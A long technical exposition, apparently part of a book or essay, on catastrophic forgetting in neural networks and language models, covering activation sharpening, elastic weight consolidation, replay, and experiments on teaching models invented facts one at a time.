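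Su and Zhang could partly tell in advance where the method was safe. For each fact, they compared how far it was from being forgotten with a measure of how much its responses to nudges changed during a trial run. When the change was smaller than the distance, the models never forgot the fact in 44,976 checks. When it was larger, most facts still survived, but every serious failure of their simplified method occurred in this group. They noticed this pattern only after seeing part of the data, and their follow-up studies produced just three failures to test it on.

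### Similar questions with different answers

In the two-weight network, the damage to fact 1 depended on how similar the keys were and how far the answer to fact 2 had to move. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out what this implies for whole tasks in a network without hidden units. Let a be the similarity of the two tasks' inputs and b the similarity of the answers that go with them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Transfer is how much learning the old task helps with the new one, and retention is how much of the old learning survives:

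transfer = a(2b − a)

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Similarity of inputs (a) | Similarity of answers (b) | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A network forgets most when it has to learn new answers to familiar inputs. McCloskey and Cohen set up something close to this when they taught a network new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. When the answers stay the same, the network forgets most if the old and new inputs are half alike, although it still forgets only slightly. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) likewise reports the most forgetting at intermediate similarity when tasks depend on similar features.

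Language models show the same dependence on similarity. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small model which countries invented places are in, then tested it on real facts it had known before. Some of the places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two further sets mixed the styles. Before teaching the model these locations, they measured how similar its internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

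| Kind of name (10,000 new facts each) | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the drop reached 39 points for spliced names but stayed between 0 and 4 points for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the drop.

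Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an overlap formula much like the one above. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only if Greece or another country overtakes Italy as its answer. In their account, pushes from different new facts partly cancel, so the typical total push grows with the square root of the number of facts. With the same overlap, a hundred times as many facts would produce about ten times the push. One new fact would rarely change an old answer that is well ahead of the alternatives. The account relies on several idealisations, and they use it only to predict which kinds of name cause more forgetting, not how much.

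### French's activation sharpening

The formula also shows why French concentrated on hidden activity. The gradient for a weight between a hidden unit and an output unit is proportional to the hidden unit's activity, so two items that activate different hidden units have almost no overlap in those weights. French measured the overlap of two hidden patterns by averaging the smaller activity at each unit. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3.

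French's remedy was to make the network use only a few highly active hidden units for each item. He called the resulting patterns "semi-distributed", because each item still uses several units but no longer uses nearly all of them. The algorithm, activation sharpening, adds an extra stage to backpropagation:

1. Present an item and record the activity of the hidden units.
2. Pick the k most active units and raise each one's activity from A to A + α(1 − A). Lower every other unit's activity from A to A − αA. The sharpening factor, α, was 0.2 in French's experiments.
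3. Treat the difference between the old and the sharpened activity as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and hidden units accordingly.
4. Present the item again, let activity run through to the output, and carry out an ordinary backpropagation step on the whole network.
5. Repeat with further items.

For example, if the hidden activities are (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and k is 1, the sharpened pattern is (0.68, 0.4, 0.4, 0.32). Each weight change moves the activities only part of the way toward this pattern, but over many rounds one unit comes to dominate. Sharpening also continues after the network has learned an item, so extra practice can make the item harder to dislodge. Extra practice made little difference in an ordinary network.

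French tried this on the network with eight hidden units that had learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. The table shows the average number of training cycles it took to restore one of the original eleven.

| Hidden units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

We would expect about two dominant units per item to work best. One per item gives eight hidden units only eight distinct patterns, too few for twelve associations, while two give 28. Larger groups provide more patterns than the network needs, and those patterns overlap more. French therefore suggested using the smallest number of dominant units, k, that gives every item its own pattern.

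The improvement is large, but it does not show that the network could gain one association without changing in other ways. French reports that the network always did very badly on an old association at the first retest. He gives no separate first-retest scores for the sharpened versions, and the table shows only how quickly they recovered. Some overlap was also unavoidable, because a hidden layer of eight units has only enough for four pairs that share no units.

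### What separation costs

A look-up table keeps every item in its own entry, so it has no interference, but as French pointed out, it cannot generalise either. The overlap formula shows that both effects come from shared weights. Network A classified "Cats have legs" as true without being trained on it, because that proposition shared weights with others the network had been trained on. We call the effect of shared weights generalisation when it improves an untrained answer and interference when it worsens a good one.

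French expected activation sharpening to weaken generalisation for this reason, but had not yet measured the effect. In later experiments on structured material, sparse coding, in which each item activates only a few units, reduced interference, but the networks also generalised less well to new examples and were worse at telling items apart.

Hiratani's formulas quantify a similar trade-off. If a different random tenth of the input units is active during each task, the similarity of the inputs is multiplied by 0.1. For tasks with identical inputs but unrelated answers, this raises retention from −1 to 0.99. When the inputs and answers are both identical, retention is also 0.99, but transfer falls from 1 to 0.19. The network avoids nearly all interference but loses most of the benefit of having seen the same task before. Silencing weakly active inputs, without a separate selection for each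 task, changed neither score in Hiratani's model.

A sparse memory can still be useful between these extremes. French's example is Sparse Distributed Memory, Pentti Kanerva's design with a million storage locations. It records each item in about a thousand of them, so two unrelated items share only about one location on average. Similar items share more, which allows some generalisation. The memory can store new items with little disturbance to old ones until it holds somewhat fewer than 100,000. After that, the patterns overlap so much that it begins to lose old items and can no longer store new ones.

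A learning method can avoid the trade-off between forgetting and generalisation, at least in simple cases, by leaving overlap alone and choosing its changes more carefully. In the two-weight network, the setting (1, −2) keeps both facts without making their keys any less similar. Hiratani also analysed a rule that penalises changes in the directions that matter for the old task, and found that it gave perfect retention without reducing transfer. French concluded that the trade-off is inevitable, and *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997) again placed look-up tables and ordinary networks at opposite ends of a spectrum. His conclusion applies to methods that protect old learning by reducing overlap, but it is too strong as a general claim.

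Too much generalisation can cause a different failure, which Sharkey and Sharkey named catastrophic remembering. It affects recognition networks like Ratcliff's, which learn to reproduce their input. After long training on many patterns, such a network may learn to copy any input to its output. It then passes every test on the old patterns but also "recognises" patterns it has never encountered, so perfect retention is not enough to show that a network has kept its separate memories. Network A could have failed in a similar way if Ramsey and colleagues had trained it only on the ten true propositions, since it could have met their standard by answering "true" to everything.

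## Can a network learn something new and keep what it knew?

The simplest way to stop a network from forgetting is to keep training it on the old material. Psychologists call this rehearsal, and engineers usually call it replay. If the network starts to get an old example wrong, training on that example again corrects the weights. This is why Hetherington and Seidenberg's network retained the old sums when they phased in new ones. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviewed several versions that chose the old items in different ways, and all of them reduced forgetting. French also pointed out that this kind of learning is "not truly sequential". People often come across old facts again, but they can remember a fact without doing so.

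### Pseudopatterns and pretraining

Rehearsal needs the old examples, which a trainer may no longer have. In 1995 Robins proposed a substitute, the pseudopattern. The trainer feeds random inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and mixes these pairs into the new training as if they were old examples. Even if the inputs are meaningless, the pairs sample the function the network has learned. French reports that pseudopatterns reduce forgetting significantly, though less than rehearsal with the original items.

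Pseudopatterns may be second best because so few of them match what the network was trained on. Network A has 16 binary inputs and so 65,536 possible input patterns, and Ramsey and colleagues trained it on 16 of them. A random pattern has a one in 4,096 chance of being one of those 16, so pseudopatterns mostly preserve the network's outputs for inputs it was never trained on. They can also hinder new learning. In the two-weight network, they would hold back the weight that has to change as well as the one that has to stay the same.

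In 1993, McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample of items from a highly structured domain, one in which many items follow the same regularities. When the network then learned new items from that domain, interference almost disappeared.

French gave two explanations of this result. In the 1999 review, he wrote that the new items closely resemble ones the network has already learned. In an earlier workshop report, he wrote that pretraining makes the network represent new items with less overlap. Either would help, though they sound like opposites, because the damage depends on both the error and the overlap. An item that fits the known regularities produces only a small error.

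The first explanation does not help much with Henry's keys, because no regularity about keys would lead anyone to expect them in the refrigerator. Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, so the network may still have got some of the old items wrong at first.

*Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that much larger networks also resist forgetting far better when pretrained than when trained from scratch, and that the resistance of pretrained networks grows with the size of both the network and the pretraining dataset.

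### Elastic weight consolidation

Another approach is to protect weights instead of answers. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

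Here θ is all the weights and biases, and L_B is the loss, or total error, on task B. The sum runs over every weight, where θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on task A would rise if that weight moved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, stiff for important weights and slack for the rest. In the two-weight network, only the first weight would have a spring, and training on fact 2 would reach the setting that fits both facts.

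They tested the method on a series of tasks in which a network had to classify handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, using a different fixed random shuffle for each task. Ordinary training on a new shuffle ruined performance on the old ones. Holding every weight equally close to its old value reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new shuffle properly. With the Fisher weighting, the network learned many shuffles in turn, and its error grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment and found much less forgetting but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

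A harder test used sets of ten Atari games. Each game counted for at most 1 point, the score of a human player, so the maximum total was 10. An agent with ordinary training never learned more than one game at a time and its total stayed below 1, while agents with the penalty learned several. The agents also returned to each game repeatedly and had a separate short-term store of recent play and a few separate parameters for each game, so the penalty was not the only thing that reduced interference between games.

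Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked whether the network had divided its weights among the tasks. When two shuffles differed in only a few pixels, both tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When they differed a lot, the tasks relied on mostly different weights near the input but shared weights near the output. So a network can keep an old skill while using some of the same weights for a new one.

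The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it can resist combined changes that would do no harm. In the device that stores x and y as a sum and a difference, a penalty meant to protect y would resist any change to either register, including equal increases to both, which would raise x and leave y unchanged.

### Self-generated replay

Language models can produce much better pseudopatterns than random inputs, because they can generate text that resembles their training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used such text for replay and found that it nearly eliminated forgetting, as long as the model had spare capacity. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

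L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the new text. For L_replay they tried two measures. One is the same prediction error, calculated on the replayed text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model now gives each possible next token with those it gave before fine-tuning:

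KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

Suppose the old model gave "Italy" a probability of 0.9 as the country of Milan and all other answers a combined 0.1. If the new model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty therefore starts to grow well before the model's preferred answer changes. On text that the old model generated, divergence and prediction error push the weights in the same direction on average, but prediction error is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer.

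The smallest experiment used a model with 2 million weights. Marek and colleagues taught it four tasks on three-digit inputs, one after another: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each task as it learned the next ones. For replay, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. This eliminated the forgetting, even though they had stored no old examples.

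They then trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made it worse at predicting the general text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model itself, and replay with ordinary prediction error came close. They also tried LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It learned less than ordinary fine-tuning yet forgot more.

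The third model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights and was further trained as an assistant. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. The model's original training data is not public, but when they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages much like ordinary training data, including the start of an article about Cinderella and some Python code.

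With the KL penalty, both this self-generated text and text from another model's training data prevented almost all the forgetting. Training on the other model's data with ordinary prediction error caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made the model learn a second new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions.

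### Room for new facts

Replay could not prevent forgetting in models that had little capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 6 million weights on a mixture of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on about 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The first version improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

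In a further test, they fine-tuned models until they reached a fixed level of Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target level but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but the smallest and most heavily trained ones never reached the target level.

Marek and colleagues estimate that a typical language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, where a bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One source for this range is *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits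 instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits stored no more information about the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead, using invented biographies. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for a different family of small models.

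The heavily trained version of the model with 6 million weights had processed 100 billion tokens. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, the model can store between 1.5 and 3 megabytes, and a single fact takes up very little of that. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person one of 200 birth cities. Picking one city out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, which is the capacity of two to four weights. The fact uses part of the network's total capacity, but it need not be stored in any particular weights.

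McCloskey and Cohen's network had room for both sets of sums, so the problem they found was not a shortage of room. A full notebook can't take another entry, but its entries are still distinct. A notebook differs from a network in that its owner can choose which entry to erase.

Capacity may not explain the whole effect. Marek and colleagues inferred how much information their models held from the models' size and error on the pretraining text, rather than measuring it. Long pretraining might also make a network harder to adjust for other reasons. Their results seem to conflict with the finding in *Effect of scale* that more pretraining data makes networks more resistant to forgetting. The two results would be consistent if extra data helps while a network has spare capacity and starts to hurt as it fills up, but neither set of experiments tests this directly.

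### Learning rate and scale

The size of each training step also matters. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English to a fixed level of error, then on Spanish to the same level, varying the learning rate in both stages. Models forgot least when the rate was high during pretraining and low during fine-tuning. After a certain point, though, halving the fine-tuning rate doubles the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. The two-weight network shows why small steps alone don't prevent forgetting, since training on fact 2 ends at the same damaging weights however small the steps are. With replay, the models could learn at a high rate without the forgetting it usually causes.

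Larger models tend to forget less, but some of that advantage may come from giving them little to learn for their size. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models of several sizes on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting as the rise in average prediction error on the old kinds of text. The rise was 0.66 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for a model with 410 million weights and 0.10 for one with 12 billion. But the larger model had far fewer new tokens per weight. In a longer run, its forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats as the Korean text increased from 40 to 160 million tokens, and Han and colleagues call forgetting at scale "deferred rather than absent".

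They also found a source of damage that has little to do with learning Korean. A language model has a separate set of output weights for each token. During the Korean training, many English tokens were never the right answer, so every correction pushed their weights slightly toward making them less likely. The pushes were tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each step by the typical size of recent pushes, which turns a small, steady push into a full-sized step. Raising one constant in Adam for the output weights alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of the eight models, with no loss of Korean. (The eighth, the smallest, had collapsed at its best learning rate.)

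Much of that interference was therefore unnecessary for gaining the new knowledge. Forgetting is harder to separate from learning when the new material uses familiar words. In that case the forgetting came mostly from changes to weights deeper in the network, and slowing those changes also slowed new learning in one of the two models tested. Replaying old material as 1 per cent of the training text also reduced forgetting, by 28 per cent in one model and 38 per cent in another.

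### What replay protects

Replay protects what the trainer replays, and protects other knowledge only to the extent that it depends on the same weights. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) demonstrated this with three assistant models of about 4 billion weights each. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 9,600 questions and answers about engineering documents, and separately on 9,600 about recent biomedical articles, then compared several kinds of replay. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

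| Replayed material | Gain on new questions | Drop on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Text generated from the opening marker alone | 15.6 points | 9.2 points |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | 15.7 points | 7.5 points |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

The text from the opening marker, the kind Marek and colleagues had used with Llama, helped much less here than the model's own answers to instructions, probably because the damage was of a different kind. After fine-tuning on short answers, the models gave short answers to everything. Before fine-tuning, one model wrote 155 words when asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. Afterwards it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that does not require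 a written answer, fell by only 0.4 points on average. Most of the 28-point drop was therefore a change in how the models responded, not a loss of beliefs.

A trainer who wants to protect something therefore has to include it, or something close to it, in the replay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds old text when the model's error on such text rises, and notes that the method can react only to forgetting that shows up in the available samples. Replay also takes up training time. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a model learning to answer medical questions forgot less when examples it had generated itself replaced some of the new ones, but it also improved less on the new task.

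### Replay and independent change

The requirement of independent change does not specify how a system gains a belief. A network meets it if, after training, it has a new answer and keeps all its unrelated old ones. The replay experiments make it very plausible that networks with shared weights can do this when they have spare capacity.

They do not quite establish it, because they mostly measure averages over whole languages, tasks or tests. A model that lost ten old facts and learned ten others could score the same as before. Preserving general knowledge while training on 200,000 Verilog examples is impressive, but Henry gains one belief, and anyone checking whether he has kept the others would have to ask about them individually.

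Replay trains the network on many old answers along with the new one. The weights behind the old answers change, and training keeps correcting them until the network gives the same answers as before. This differs from adding an entry to a list, which leaves the other entries untouched. Self-generated replay at least removes the need for an outside store of old examples, because the network can produce its own. Some theories of memory give the hippocampus a similar role in the brain.

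But a penalty on changed answers applies to every answer in the replay, including any that ought to change. Suppose Henry believes that his keys are in his jacket, and someone tells him they are in the refrigerator. Replay based on his earlier beliefs could include both that his keys are in his jacket and that his sister is in Leeds, and the penalty would discourage changing either belief equally. Few samples from a large model will touch on any one new fact, so in practice the penalty may rarely obstruct a revision. But to ensure that it never does, the trainer would have to work out beforehand which old beliefs the new one bears on and leave them out of the replay.

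## What happens when a language model is taught facts one by one?

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied a case much closer to Henry's than the replay experiments had. They taught language models invented facts one at a time, so each new fact was added to weights the earlier ones had already changed, and then asked about every fact separately. After twenty facts, models that had learned by simple repetition correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen.

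### A metal that melts in the cold

One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the others also conflict with general knowledge, so a model is unlikely to guess them. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion weights. Before training, it answered 4% of the questions correctly, and 91% when its prompt (the text it responds to) included the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues used five types of question, none of which appeared in training.

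| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it differ from an ordinary metal when cooled? | It melts |

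Each answer received a strict score and a lenient score. Strict scoring requires the conclusion that the question asks for, while lenient scoring also accepts an answer that states the fact without using it. For example, a model that answers the question about the vessel by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C is correct under lenient scoring but wrong under strict scoring. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but fails to apply it.

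Strict scoring is the better test of belief because beliefs are supposed to affect behaviour. A model that can recite the sentence about Zorvathine but would still pour liquid nitrogen into the vessel at best partly believes it, in the usual sense of the word.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a fact. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts. In both cases, they trained the model with LoRA and merged the added weights into it before teaching the next fact.

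The difference appeared after the model was taught a single fact. With repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, but with varied examples the gap was only 3 or 4 points. The pattern was the same in a model with 8 billion weights, and when all the weights of the smaller model were trained directly. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

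The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model might have practiced what the test measured. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 rewordings and simple recall questions that left out the consequences. The gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so training on many forms of the fact was enough to make the model much better at using it.

### Twenty facts in a row

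In the main experiment, a model was taught twenty facts in sequence and then tested on the first nineteen. The experiment also tested distillation, which trains a model to match the answers of a copy of itself that has the new fact in its prompt. In off-policy distillation, the copy writes the practice answers. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes them, and the copy supplies the target probabilities for each next token. The table shows strict accuracy on four of the five question types, excluding counterfactual questions.

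| Training method for every fact | Accuracy on facts 1–19 after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave similar results, with 2.9% for repetition and 36.8% for varied examples. None of these methods rehearsed the earlier facts.

Later facts about other things are not evidence about Zorvathine, so these losses are interference. Even the best result falls well short of Henry's case. But the same model, learning the same facts in the same order, lost far more with one kind of training than with another, so the 1% reflects the training method more than the limits of what the weights can hold.

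To find out which stage of teaching mattered, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the method separately for each stage. They repeated this with 24 different first facts, with three runs for each. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the ten others had been taught.

| Method for the first fact | Later facts by repetition | Later facts by varied examples |
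|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

In these experiments, how long a model retains a fact depends mostly on what it learns afterwards. Switching the later facts from repetition to varied examples raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average. Making the same switch for the first fact lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. This fits French's finding that extra practice hardly protects an old association.

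The training also hurt performance on questions unrelated to the invented facts. O'Neill and colleagues tested the models on 100 items covering school mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions. After the models were taught twenty facts with varied examples, the gentler method, their average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of the drop may come from a change in how the models respond, as with the short answers in the *InstructReplay* experiments, but it is a large drop for only twenty facts.

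### Why the later training matters so much

Varied examples may do less damage simply because they change the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, and they note that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more overall than 24 steps on different examples. Steps on the same sentence presumably move the weights in much the same direction, while steps on different examples partly cancel out.

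However, the size of the change in the weights predicts forgetting poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with several other possible predictors. The best predictor was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's outputs, measured by KL divergence. Marek and colleagues used the same quantity as a penalty during replay.

Their clearest test used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any odd label counted as correct for an odd digit, and any even label for an even digit, so many different sets of outputs were perfect. The shift in the network's outputs on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. They also worked out which perfect solution required the smallest shift, and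 training the network directly on that solution caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. In language models, the shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some larger shifts caused less forgetting than smaller ones. A fair comparison between repetition and varied examples would therefore match how much each changes the model's outputs as well as its weights. Even then, some of the difference might remain unexplained.

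The content of the facts may also have made the forgetting worse. For *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues taught 2,000 facts to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and then taught it 1,000 more. When the second batch was new but contradicted nothing, the model was still about 93% accurate on the first after ordinary fine-tuning. They then trained it on statements that contradicted the second batch. Its accuracy on the first batch, which was unrelated to those statements, dropped below 60%, even when the statements contradicted only 10 to 100 facts.

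The overlap formula suggests a reason, since the size of each training step depends on the error, and the error is large when a model starts out confident in a different answer. In line with this, when Clemente and colleagues trained all the weights, they needed twice as many passes through the data to teach contradictory facts as to teach new ones. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also appeared when they used LoRA with identical settings for both kinds of fact.

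O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their own facts conflict with what the model had learned before. But because Zorvathine is a made-up name, the model had no earlier answer about it, only a general expectation about metals. It is unclear whether such indirect conflicts are as harmful as the direct contradictions in GPT-2.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference by adding a penalty that made the input directions of each new LoRA update closer to orthogonal (at right angles) to those of earlier updates. The penalty cut their average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (fully orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on the application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is not a clear improvement.

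The updates had very little overlap to remove. Each used 16 directions in a space of 2,560, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 16/2,560, or 0.006. The updates were therefore already almost as separate as randomly chosen ones, and the model still forgot. The penalty also separates the updates only from one another, whereas the damage to an old answer depends on how the new update overlaps with everything that answer relies on, including weights from the original training.

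### Traces of the lost facts

A model that fails every question about a fact may still show signs of having learned it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact, scaled so that 0 was the value before the model learned the fact and 1 was the value immediately after.

In 54 cases, the model failed every question at the end of the sequence about a fact it had been taught by repetition, yet it had kept a median of 69% of the original gain in the log-probability of the fact's sentence. Because the scale is logarithmic, losing the rest of the gain can still make the sentence much less likely. For example, if learning a fact raised the log-probability of its sentence from −40 to −10, keeping 69% of the gain would leave it at −19.3. The sentence would then be about a billion times as likely as before the model learned the fact,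 but about eleven thousand times less likely than just afterwards.

Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (69%) contained something from a fact the model had learned later. We might expect this if repetition teaches the model a sentence but not when to use it. Every training example rewards the same statement, and nothing in the training shows when that statement is the wrong answer.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the models had lost access to the facts but kept some trace of them. They call their evidence indirect because it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact. Part of the surviving gain could also come from the other training, since training on nineteen short statements might make any statement in that style more likely. Hetherington and Seidenberg had the same problem with savings, and could separate what the network had retained from the effect of other training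 only by comparing old sums with new ones.

General damage can't explain most of the forgetting. After a model had learned twenty facts from varied examples, it answered about 46% of the application and composition questions correctly. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact back in the prompt, it answered 77% correctly, so it could still reason about most of the facts when they were provided.

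### What one strange text can do

Besides causing a model to lose old answers, a new fact can turn up where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a short, fanciful text about hurricanes that ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

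They called this effect priming and measured it on 1,320 texts, each in a separate experiment. Every text contained one of twelve keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. The priming score is the average, over a set of test prompts, of

probability of the keyword after training / probability of the keyword before training

A ratio like this can be large even when the keyword remains unlikely, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is hundredfold. But Sun and colleagues also let the model write freely and found that it used the keyword more often, sometimes in place of answers it had previously given with high confidence.

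The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. There was little priming when that probability was above about one in a thousand, and much more when it was lower. The pattern held in three families of models. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce it, even with twenty rounds of other training between presentations.

A feeling's association with vermilion is no evidence about the colour of sand, so as a change of belief this is clearly interference rather than inference. However, a language model is originally trained to predict text, and someone guessing the next word of a document could reasonably raise their estimate for a rare word they had recently seen. But that would be a conclusion about what people write, and it doesn't justify changing the answer to a question about sand.

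A text about a colour had some influence on prompts about countries or jobs, but far less than on prompts about other colours. Similarity mattered in the same way for the invented place names that Kaplan and colleagues used.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the priming. One was to rewrite the text so that the keyword was less surprising. For example, one text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the new version first described them as a bright red-orange. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in one family of models and 50% in the other two. The other was to train the model as usual and then undo the largest 8% of the changes to its weights. In the first family, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, and the model still completed the original text largely as well as before.

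The second result bears on whether beliefs can change independently, because if a model can keep a text after losing most of its side effects, those side effects were not necessary for storing it. But the memory test was easy. It measured only the probability of the keyword in its original sentence, so it would not distinguish a model that could use the fact from one that could only finish the sentence. Sun and colleagues also say they don't know why the method works, or why surprising words spread in the first place.

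*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of text, reports that facts that conflicted with common knowledge survived tens of thousands of further training updates, while mundane and jumbled versions were less durable. This seems hard to reconcile with models that forget nineteen facts out of twenty. The later training may explain the difference, since the crossed experiment showed that survival depends heavily on it. A long run of ordinary text may cause less forgetting than a few bursts of repetition, each on a single sentence.

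### Changing a few memory slots

If shared weights cause the damage, it matters which weights a model needs to change to learn a fact. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. In some versions, they updated only the attention layers, which move information between words. In others, they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately.

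| Weights in training | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |

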